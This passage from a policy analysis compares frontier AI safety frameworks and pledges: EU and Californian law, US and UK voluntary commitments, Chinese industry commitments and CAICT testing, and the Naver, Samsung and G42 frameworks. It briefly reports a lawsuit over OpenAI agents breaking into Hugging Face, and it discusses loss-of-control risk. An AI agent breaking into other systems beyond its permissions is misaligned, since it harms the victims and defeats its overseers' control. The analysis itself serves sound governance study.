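Legal requirements also make convergence harder to measure. Compliance documents should become very similar, because companies write them to answer the same statutory questions, while voluntary policies could drift apart. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about convergence depending on which set of documents they compare.

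### Did the law bring in anyone new?

The European Commission's August 2025 list of the Code's signatories included six of the twelve publishers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA were not on the list.

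IBM and Mistral, two Seoul signatories without a published framework, also signed the Code, but it lets them send a framework to the AI Office without publishing it. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories.

SB 53's scope helps explain why it had not led a thirteenth company to publish a framework by September 2026. It applies in full only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three such models in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because developers often keep their training figures secret and Anthropic has prepared to comply. Even so, the companies that meet both conditions had probably already published frameworks. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, which adds about fifteen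 models by CSIS's count. EU rules can therefore cover more developers, but they don't require those developers to publish their frameworks.

The timing of revisions fits legal coercion better than the number of publishers does. xAI issued a new version in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Between February and July 2026, six companies revised their frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft and Naver, which had never issued a second numbered version. Meta wrote a longer framework even though it had refused to sign the Code. But Naver had not signed the Code either, and it is doubtful that SB 53 covers it. Naver's home country, South Korea, has its own AI law, and some companies may have been due for a review.

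Law has therefore partly replaced imitation as a reason to keep and update a framework, but not as a reason to write a first one. The twelve companies would now find it harder to abandon their frameworks, but most of the others can still do without one, as they did when the only pressure was a promise made in Seoul.

Law can also affect companies through the courts. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, brought mainly under California's computer crime law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

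### The voluntary pacts of 2026

The American federal government has no law of this kind and has relied on agreements with companies. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The government discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies but did not publish it, and smaller developers were unhappy. Developers cannot copy rules they cannot read, so the framework will spread only as far as the government shares it.

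The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed at the end of September and was public. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House. According to Duball, they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to a board-level committee that would review reports on these controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

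These obligations are new for some signatories. xAI had shown no sign of a meaningful safety team, and Meta's and NVIDIA's frameworks had scored zero for internal audit. All six companies also promised outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York had decided not to require. The promise about break-ins responds to that summer's incidents, whereas most frameworks focus on what people might do with a model. But as Duball describes them, none of the four points requires a capability threshold or a halting condition.

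Two months later, the White House gave companies until 31 December 2026 to create internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation, and until 31 January 2027 to establish internal controls and independent review committees. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines. The Seoul deadline had no penalty, yet it prompted a burst of publication. But all six signatories of the Joint Commitment already had frameworks, so even full compliance would not increase the number of companies that have published one.

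Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. If the companies let outsiders see what they have set up by the deadlines, there will be some evidence about who is right.

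The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are much more general. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles and AI leaders at a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. According to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, the talks included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

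It is unclear whether any company has formally signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to "signatories", but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the document lists none. Helping to draft principles is a weaker commitment than signing them, so it would be a mistake to count these six companies as having joined another agreement.

Only one of the ten principles closely resembles a framework. According to *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (ABC Color, 2026), it describes caution at the frontier as common sense and calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm. Others would keep humans responsible for decisions to kill, convict or deny medical care, and some concern the environment, work and education. The principles do not specify who should do the testing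 or what should happen if a model fails. *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Ditchley's stated aim is to help people ask the right questions, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The six companies had already promised more specific testing in their own frameworks, and a developer without a framework could endorse all ten principles without writing one.

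## Where do the Chinese commitments come from?

DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks or signed the Seoul commitments, but both have made public safety promises in China. On 24 December 2024, they and 15 other Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a body that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The other signatories include Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance (through its cloud business), and the three Chinese companies that have also signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. CAICT, the ministry's research academy, drafted the text, according to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*.

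Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. They came seven months after the Seoul summit and seven weeks before the one in Paris, so the AIIA may have copied the Seoul text. If it did, the template spread despite a political divide that has blocked most formal cooperation on AI. But China was already regulating and testing AI models before Seoul, and it might have arrived at similar promises independently.

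### Six promises compared with Seoul's

The left column summarises the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

| AIIA commitment | Closest promise at Seoul | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a safety leader and team, set risk baselines, and manage risk from development to deployment | Assign internal responsibility, provide resources and assess risks | The AIIA adds safety measures for open-source releases |
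| 2. Test and red-team models before each release or update | Assess and red-team frontier models | The AIIA stresses industry, education, health, finance and law, while Seoul stresses severe threats |
| 3. Protect training data and users' data | Protect unreleased model weights | The AIIA covers poisoned data, business secrets and privacy, but does not mention weights |
| 4. Monitor software and hardware, run penetration tests and prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights | The AIIA goes into much more detail about infrastructure |
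| 5. Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Tell the public how the company is carrying out its commitments | The AIIA does not ask for a framework |
| 6. Research frontier risks and use AI to help with social problems | Research risks and use AI on global problems | The AIIA names AI agents and robots |

The AIIA left out the most demanding parts of the Seoul commitments. Its signatories do not have to set thresholds for severe risk, say what they will do when a model crosses one, or stop if they cannot reduce the risk. They also do not have to explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

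Suppose a company finds that its new model gives novices real help with a known biological weapon, and that none of its safeguards work. The Seoul commitments would require it to withhold the model if the remaining risk was above the company's threshold. The AIIA commitments would require it to have a safety team, test the model and tell the public about potential risks, but it could then release the model without breaking any of the six commitments.

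The nearest thing to a threshold is the "risk baseline" in the first commitment. Companies promise to set realistic baselines, but the AIIA does not say what happens if a model falls short of one. It also does not say what a baseline should measure, so one company could choose a limit on help with weapons while another chooses a maximum share of rude answers.

### The case that the AIIA borrowed from Seoul

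Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. He points to similar promises and sometimes identical language. Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, more research on risk, and the use of AI on major problems facing the world. The last promise is the most suggestive of a link, because a drafter concerned only with safety would have had little reason to include it. But "AI for good" is also a common slogan in China and at the United Nations, so the AIIA could have taken the idea from elsewhere.

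People in China knew about the Seoul text. Zhipu had signed it, and the text's creators had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. The best evidence is CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk that appeared in the same month as the AIIA commitments. It explains that the Seoul signatories had agreed to set risk thresholds and to suspend development and deployment when the risk was too great. CAICT, which drafted the AIIA commitments, therefore knew about both features, but the commitments include neither.

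CAICT also knew the companies' own frameworks. According to Concordia AI, it asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is good evidence that those frameworks influenced how CAICT wanted companies to carry out the commitments, but weaker evidence that they influenced the text, which was already finished.

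Singer argues that Chinese officials often prepare to join an international effort by starting a domestic one, because an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if people can trace it to Chinese roots. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Singer saw the same pattern in the timing of the AIIA commitments and thought they might lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did so within weeks, but the other 14 companies that had signed only the AIIA commitments did not.

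### The case for domestic sources

China had rules for public AI services before the Seoul summit. The Interim Measures of August 2023 require companies to register models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before releasing them. CAICT reported that 252 generative AI products had completed the filing process by November 2024. Chinese companies that promised to test their models before release were therefore often promising something the law already required.

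The AIIA had also used industry pledges before. Singer himself notes that its working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced a self-discipline pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020, and that these became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies in China therefore had a reason unrelated to Seoul to take an AIIA pledge seriously, since they might learn from it what the next regulation would contain, and signing gave them some chance to influence that regulation.

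Safety testing had also started before the Seoul summit. CAICT and the AIIA set up a safety governance committee in December 2023 and launched a benchmark, a standard set of tests, in April 2024, a month before the summit. The benchmark had more than 500,000 test inputs, covering prohibited content, information leaks and social ethics, and more than 80 templates for attacking a model through its prompts.

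The commitments may also draw on emergency planning. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In December 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a draft guide that applied these four phases to generative AI. The AIIA's fourth commitment likewise calls for emergency procedures, a clear division of responsibility and improvements after an incident.

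*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Sheehan says that regulators first built the system of registration, testing and standards to protect the state's control over information, and later used the same tools for other problems, such as companion chatbots. But he says that China's AI policy community also learns readily from American ideas. The domestic system can therefore explain why Chinese companies already tested their models, but the AIIA may still have copied its pledge.

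### Tracing features to one source

Red-teaming and safety teams appear in both traditions, so their presence in the AIIA commitments is weak evidence of where the AIIA got them. A better test is to look for features that only one tradition had and check which of them the AIIA used.

| Feature | Seoul commitments | Chinese rules and guidance by December 2024 | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
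| Published thresholds for severe risk | Yes | No | No |
| Stopping if the risk is too high | Yes | Advice only | No |
| Publishing a framework by a deadline | Yes | No | No |
| Dealing with open-source risks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dealing with poisoned training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency procedures for incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Upholding "core socialist values" | No | Yes | No |

The AIIA's commitments include three of the Chinese features and none of those found only in the Seoul commitments. The test therefore suggests that most of the content came from domestic sources. But the content may not be purely Chinese, because cybersecurity specialists everywhere worry about poisoned data and plan for incidents, and CAICT's 2024 report cites American government work on data poisoning.

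The Chinese commitments contain no halting condition like the one in the Seoul commitments, although CAICT, which drafted them, had already recommended one to individual organisations. Its 2024 report advises them to postpone or cancel a deployment if a high-priority risk would have a serious effect and they cannot reduce it soon.

Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after a crackdown on technology companies had hurt the industry. The AIIA may also have wanted as many signatures as possible. Another possible reason is that a promise to stop matters less where regulators can already block a launch. But the regulators' assessments mainly concerned content and fairness, so a model could pass them while being dangerously good at biology.

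The commitments don't mention socialist values, which the Interim Measures require companies to uphold. Drafters who were only summarising Chinese rules would probably have included them. The drafters were probably also writing for foreigners. The English text describes such commitments as important for winning the trust of the "global community". In the updated version of July 2025, the Chinese text refers to the trust of society, while the English text refers to the "international community".

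### A local version of a foreign idea

Localisation explains this mixture better than copying or independent invention does. In localisation, local experts adapt a foreign norm to fit existing beliefs. The AIIA probably took the timing from the summits, and perhaps also the idea of a joint public promise about advanced AI. It mostly promised things that Chinese regulators and companies already did, and left out what did not suit them.

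The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a clearer example. Its founders introduced it at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Unlike the British institute, which is a new government body that tests models, CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that internationally connected Chinese scientists and policy experts had promoted the idea for years, and that a network spared the government from choosing among competing institutions.

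The borrowed idea of a safety institute changed considerably in China. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, and that in October 2025 it still had no staff of its own, no budget and no website in Chinese. An organisation like this could exist mostly for the recognition it brings, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of ceremonial adoption would predict. But several of its members test models, so some of a safety institute's work does happen in China even though CnAISDA has no staff of its own.

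CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Chinese institutions were therefore willing to endorse thresholds in Paris less than two months after the AIIA had left them out of its pledge for companies. This may be because it's easier to endorse a threshold in a statement about global governance than in a promise about one's own products.

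### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that contains much of what the AIIA had omitted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the framework uses two kinds of limit, yellow lines and red lines, to divide risks into three levels. A yellow line is an early warning, and as a model approaches one, its developer should add protections and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on developing the model or releasing it to the public.

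The framework has detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One of its biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Under the framework, developers should estimate a model's abilities before they build it, using scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing power. They should then test the model before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards.

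This is close to the if-then structure that METR and Anthropic introduced in 2023. The framework draws on foreign work most clearly in its tests. Zhang and colleagues report that for biology it prescribes two question sets, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both of which come from American researchers. When the laboratory and Concordia AI used the framework to analyse Chinese and foreign models, they ran evaluations with Inspect, software from the British AI safety institute. Elmgren and colleagues say that this work builds on global best practice, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw it as a sign of convergence with American and British testing.

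Both sets of borrowed tests consist of written questions, so they cannot show whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory.

The framework also makes it less likely that the AIIA left out thresholds and red lines because they were unacceptable in China. If they had been, a state-backed laboratory would probably not have published them at the country's main AI conference. The AIIA more likely left them out because it needed signatures from companies that would have had to keep these promises while competing with one another and with American developers. The laboratory and Concordia AI, which works closely with foreign safety researchers, were by contrast offering a model for others to follow.

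So far, the companies have not publicly followed the laboratory's example. In August 2026, Concordia AI, which evaluates models independently, announced that several had crossed a key threshold on its risk monitoring platform. As an outside evaluator, it can't make a developer withhold a model.

### TC260's framework

TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework has a different purpose, which is to guide the whole country. TC260 published it with China's national computer emergency team in September 2024. It covers risks within AI systems, risks from how people apply them and risks to society. According to Zhang and colleagues, these risks include the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models. Chinese officials were therefore discussing the same extreme dangers as Anthropic and OpenAI three months before the AIIA wrote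 its pledge, which did not mention weapons.

TC260 grades an AI system's risks by its setting, its scale of use and its level of intelligence. A capability threshold depends only on the last of these, or something close to it. Under TC260's approach, the same model might be low-risk when it writes advertisements and high-risk when it helps run a power station. Grading by setting works well for accidents, where the harm depends on what the system controls, but less well for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a model sold for writing advertisements.

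The second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governance principle and called for more agreement on a joint response. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Concordia AI covered it on 23 September as a guide to China's position before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump. Two weeks earlier, Concordia had reported that China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. Chinese officials have moved towards the concerns of the Western frameworks, at least in the dangers they name.

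The framework also supplies topics for technical standards. In January 2025, TC260 drafted a plan for 24 current and future standards, including some on loss of control, testing and the safety of AI agents. An approved national standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk and sets numerical criteria for the tests a generative AI service should pass before release. These criteria apply mostly to harms such as prohibited content, discrimination and unreliable service, which are easier to measure than a small chance of catastrophe.

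### What did the signatories disclose?

If the AIIA commitments are a local version that companies mean and follow, they should have changed what the companies do. The main evidence comes from CAICT, which says in its 2026 report that 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices in July 2025, including safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency arrangements. By the time of the report, 22 companies had signed the commitments.

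Chinese companies responded better to CAICT than they had to the Seoul commitments, when none of them published the framework it had promised. CAICT was closer to the signatories and followed up with a specific request, but it also asked for less. Eighteen companies gave 43 examples, an average of about 2.4 each for six commitments. The examples were meant to be typical, so companies may have done more than they disclosed.

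CAICT collected these accounts but does not claim to have verified them. It says that industry could in future use tests and work with third parties to ensure that disclosures are true and that the measures work. The disclosures show that most signatories were willing to describe some safety work in public, which is more than signing a pledge. They do not show that any company delayed or changed a model because of the commitments.

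Other evidence about conduct is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills. If so, the company looked for some of the dangers that Western frameworks cover. But it did not publish the evaluations, although the AIIA's sixth commitment calls for sharing research findings with the public. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. The first commitment requires a dedicated team, but ByteDance could have had other reasons to create one nearly two years after signing.

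### Was there a second round?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments, but this does not fit the documents well. The claim matters because a company that signs once and then refuses to sign again might be losing interest in safety.

CAICT and other institutions presented CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), or China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA's members launched it without a list of companies. CAICT said it would put the new framework into practice with the companies that had signed, through disclosure and testing. In its 2026 report, CAICT counts signatures only for the December 2024 commitments and mentions the July framework separately as something it led.

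Zhang and colleagues say that five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed the updated commitments. Together with the original 17, that makes 22, which matches CAICT's total for the December commitments. The simplest explanation is that five newcomers joined the existing pledge around the time of the conference. DeepSeek would not be listed among them because it had already signed. CAICT's count is probably more reliable, since the academy manages the pledge. Zhang and colleagues also quote promises from the 2024 commitments, such as "alignment checks", that do not appear in the AIIA's English text.

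DeepSeek's supposed absence is therefore weak evidence that it had backed away from its promises. It may have been among the 18 companies that disclosed their practices that month, but CAICT does not name them in its report.

CAICT presented the July text as the old commitments with additions, and it does add a seventh, on international cooperation. The sixth now commits companies to assessing how people could abuse AI in frontier fields and to preventing abuse in high-risk situations, which could include weapons. It no longer commits them to assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, as the 2024 version did. CnAISDA thus moved closer to Western frameworks on misuse but further from them on loss of control, in the same year that TC260 made loss of control a principle. The text still has no thresholds or halting condition.

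### Have the Chinese signatories kept their Seoul promises?

Elmgren and colleagues also say that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They were right about the promise to publish a framework, which none of the companies had kept by September 2026. But the companies also promised to assign responsibility for safety and to test their models. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI may have done either, and nobody outside can say with confidence that they have not.

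Concordia AI's briefing of 10 September 2026 covers the staged release of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). In a staged release, a developer gives some users access before others, or releases some forms of the model first. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still act on them, which matters most for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released.

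Safety frameworks are supposed to produce this kind of caution, but Z.ai has not published one. The caution would resemble a halting condition if Z.ai had decided in advance which test results would delay the next stage. Without such a rule, the company can move to the next stage whenever it likes, and customers cannot tell whether they are seeing a safety measure or an ordinary product launch.

### CAICT's tests

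The risks CAICT tests for are now closer to those in Western frameworks. Its benchmark has grown to more than a million test items, and the 2025 version includes a section on frontier risks alongside those on content, protection, applications and specific settings. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which CAICT evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high-risk.

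One of CAICT's measures was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. OpenAI's biological threshold also depends on what a model lets a novice do, so CAICT was measuring something close to a dangerous capability and not just the legality of a model's answers. CAICT probably learned from the risk assessment methods of the European Union, Britain and major AI developers, since the report discusses them.

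CAICT's ratings may influence companies because CAICT has links to the ministry. But a high-risk rating based only on a success rate could overstate or understate how much the model helps attackers, because it does not compare the model with tools they already have. OpenAI's biological threshold includes such a comparison.

In its 2026 report, CAICT advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and offers OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework as an example. CAICT says the framework has four risk levels and a persuasion category, and lets OpenAI deploy only models rated medium or below. These features come from the first version, which OpenAI had replaced nine months earlier. The mistake is good evidence that CAICT drew on OpenAI's work. It also shows that a version of a framework can keep spreading after its author has replaced it.

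CAICT also changed how it described the Seoul commitments. In 2024 it mentioned thresholds and the promise to pause. In 2026 it said only that the companies had promised to complete specified tests before release, which makes the Seoul commitments sound much more like the AIIA's.

### Frameworks as emergency plans

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require what the AIIA left out. Developers of frontier models would have to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a "frontier safety policy", their term for the kind of framework Western companies have written. They start from China's own emergency system. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a risk that needs monitoring. In April 2025, President Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

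Zhang and colleagues fit a safety framework into the first two phases of China's emergency law. During prevention and preparedness, a developer would announce its tests, thresholds and safeguards. During monitoring and early warning, it would run those tests at fixed intervals and act on the results. They compare this to building codes that make fires less likely, rather than fire escapes, which help only once a building is burning.

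Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, deliberately adapt a policy tool from abroad to China by presenting it as a way to finish something the country has already begun. Their proposal could succeed where the Seoul commitments have not, because officials would not have to adopt a foreign promise, and companies would have to answer to a regulator they already deal with.

The comparison with natural disasters is limited because the early warning for a dangerous model comes from tests that its developer designs and runs, whereas officials can measure an earthquake or count infections without anyone's cooperation. Chinese regulators already review models before release, so they could demand the test results or repeat the tests. They would need staff who know how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, and CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are among the few places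 in China where such people work.

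## What did Korean and Gulf companies take over and change?

While Chinese companies signed a pledge that a state research academy had drafted for them, the Korean and Gulf companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to decide for themselves how much of the Western template to use. Four of them made very different choices. In South Korea, Naver published a framework within weeks and later rewrote it, while Samsung published a policy for the AI on its devices. In Abu Dhabi, G42 followed the template closely and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) published nothing.

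### Naver's first framework

Naver runs search, shopping and other online services, and develops the HyperCLOVA X family of language models. Its first framework (Naver, 2024) covers two dangers, loss of control and misuse, and uses a different tool for each.

Naver defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". It monitors this risk with a scale that sorts AI systems into three types. "Frontier" systems, the most capable ones that exist or will exist in the next few years, should be evaluated every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Less advanced systems have no schedule, and Naver will decide later what to do about more advanced ones. The scale sets when to test frontier systems but doesn't define what result would count as dangerous. This helps explain why METR found no capability thresholds in the framework.

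The sixfold figure probably came from Google DeepMind, which had published its framework exactly a month earlier. But Google DeepMind applied the figure to effective compute, while Naver applies it to performance, which it suggests estimating from computing power. Computing power can easily grow sixfold, but a model that already answers half the questions in a test correctly can't answer six times as many. Naver seems to have kept the number and changed what it measures, which suggests that it borrowed the figure rather than working out its own schedule.

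For misuse, Naver classifies systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safeguards (low or high). Its example of a special use is making biochemical weapons. If a chatbot for the general public could help someone make them, Naver would have to block that ability and delay the launch until the risk was low enough. If a special-purpose system had a high need for safeguards, Naver would not deploy it at all.

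This is a condition for halting deployment, and one of the five elements, out of nine, that METR found in Naver's framework. But Naver doesn't say how much help with a weapon a model would have to give for the need for safeguards to be "high". It also doesn't promise to protect model weights from theft, to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, or to stop developing a dangerous model.

Naver put more work into local risks. It tests HyperCLOVA X with datasets about Korean culture and society. In April 2024 it also held a contest in which participants attacked language models to expose bias, disinformation, help with cyberattacks and other harms. Foreign companies are unlikely to do much of this testing, but it has little to do with the risk of humanity being disempowered.

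### From models to services

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published in July, changed most of the original approach.

| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, mainly its language models | Services, which may combine several models |
| Main dangers | Loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons | Physical harm, economic harm and unjust discrimination |
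| When it assesses them | Every three months, or after a sixfold increase in performance | Before launch for the riskiest services, with further evaluations afterwards |
| Strictest response | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating |
| Who does the daily safety work | Teams meeting in a Future AI Center | Service teams, guided by a dedicated AI Safety Center |

Naver's reasons are sensible. Its services now use other companies' models as well as its own, and it can't schedule tests during the training of a model that another company trains. The same model may also need different safeguards in a shopping assistant than in a medical service. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said the challenge is now to run services that combine various models and have tens of millions of users (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to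 Include Users and Services*).

Naver's approach can miss a dangerous model inside a harmless-looking service. Naver reserves its highest risk category for uses that count as "high-impact" under South Korea's AI Basic Act. A shopping assistant would presumably fall outside that category, even if its underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Naver would still have to choose safety measures before launch, but version 2.0 mentions neither weapons nor loss of control, so it gives staff no instruction to look for this danger. It also doesn't specify what happens to a service that fails its safety evaluation. By METR's method, version 2.0 would probably score lower than the framework it replaced.

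Zhu counts 24 material changes between the two versions, 11 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Naver fully announced only one of these, the replacement of the quarterly tests and the sixfold trigger. Zhu warns that the count exaggerates the additions, because the 2024 framework was public only as an English summary. Naver now also offers that framework as a document in English and Korean. The English document has the same rules as the web page Naver posted in August 2024, plus a chapter on future plans. It lists a centre that Naver founded in March 2026 as its manager, so Naver must have edited the file after 2024, and the chapter may have been added then.

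Some parts of the new framework are stronger. The AI Safety Center must remain independent while it supports the teams that build services, and Naver promises to consult outside experts on evaluations and important decisions. According to Lee, Naver also says it applied the new review procedure to a service called AI Tab, from its design to its launch in June, a month before the framework came out. Only Naver's own account supports this, but if it is true, Naver was using the procedure before it published the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if the adoption were only ceremonial.

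### Samsung and the other Seoul pledge

On 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul commitments were announced, 14 companies agreed to a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge. Samsung, Naver, Google and IBM joined both. TRT World reported that the 14 companies promised to minimise risks, enable robust evaluations of capabilities and safety, and continue research on responsible development. They also promised to use AI to help socially vulnerable people, but did not explain how.

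The Business Pledge is much easier to keep than the Seoul commitments, which require a company to decide which risks are intolerable and explain how it will avoid them. As TRT World describes the pledge, a company could keep it by testing its models in whatever way it liked and supporting a social project.

Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, says that at the Paris summit in February 2025 the company fulfilled its commitments under the Business Pledge, partly by announcing an AI safety framework. The page describes Samsung's part in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits but doesn't mention the Seoul commitments.

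Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers on-device AI, which runs on a phone or an appliance instead of in a data centre. Staff check the quality and privacy of training data and keep records of each dataset and model. They test the model with public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and compare it with other models. A red team attacks it in an isolated environment. If the tests find a weakness, the developers might retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

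This is a reasonable way to find ordinary faults in a consumer product, but it leaves out most of what Samsung promised at Seoul. Samsung sets no threshold for severe risk and describes no situation in which it would withhold a model or stop developing it. Samsung says on its ethics page that it also evaluates models for "dangerous information", which could include instructions for weapons, but it doesn't say how much would be unacceptable.

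Samsung's best defence would be that a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to be at the frontier. That would justify simpler tests for phones, but the framework doesn't cover any larger model Samsung might run in a data centre. Samsung could also have said that it had no frontier model and explained what it would do if it built one. A company that doesn't expect to build one soon can easily make such a promise.

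LG, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, also important South Korean AI companies, did not sign the Seoul commitments and were not among Zhu's twelve publishers in September 2026. They may have ethics or product safety policies like Samsung's, which Zhu's collection would exclude. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called Naver's 2024 framework the first attempt of its kind in the country. More than two years later, Naver was still the only Korean company on Zhu's list, so its example had not led other Korean companies to publish similar frameworks.

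### Two neighbours in Abu Dhabi

G42's framework has all nine of METR's elements and ranked third for detail, at 24%, in the study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI. METR and SaferAI had both advised G42.

G42 monitors two dangerous capabilities: offensive cybersecurity and help with biological threats. Its biological threshold covers help for beginners as well as help with designing new weapons that could do substantially more damage. G42 also wants to develop safeguards for biological design tools, which are specialised models for work such as designing proteins, but admits there is less research on how to test them. Under a related rule in METR's draft for developers behind the frontier, a company that specially trains a model on chemical or biological data must move to the stricter measures, however badly the model does on general tests.

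G42's press release describes a slightly broader policy than its framework does. The press release lists thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", biology and cybersecurity, but the framework's list of capabilities to monitor, as METR quotes it, has only the last two. G42 calls that list initial, so it may intend to add the third. In the press release, G42 also promises internal audits, yearly external reviews and a transparency report. These promises are useful because outsiders can check whether a report appears, but can't easily check whether G42 tested a model properly.

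As of September 2026, Zhu still did not count TII, which develops the Falcon language models, among the developers that had published safety frameworks. TII's chief executive, Ray O Johnson, told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi had focused on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design", and the magazine says TII works on safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks. TII may therefore have internal procedures, but it promised at Seoul to publish them. Like Mistral, it has released models for anyone to download, which rules out many of the usual safeguards.

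### Why did G42 copy more closely than Naver?

Stelling and colleagues do not count G42 among the leaders in capability, so it is less likely than those leaders to have to keep an ambitious promise soon. Under METR's draft for developers behind the frontier, G42 could also put off the more expensive evaluations. There is no public evidence that G42 used this draft, but METR advised the company and could have suggested something similar.

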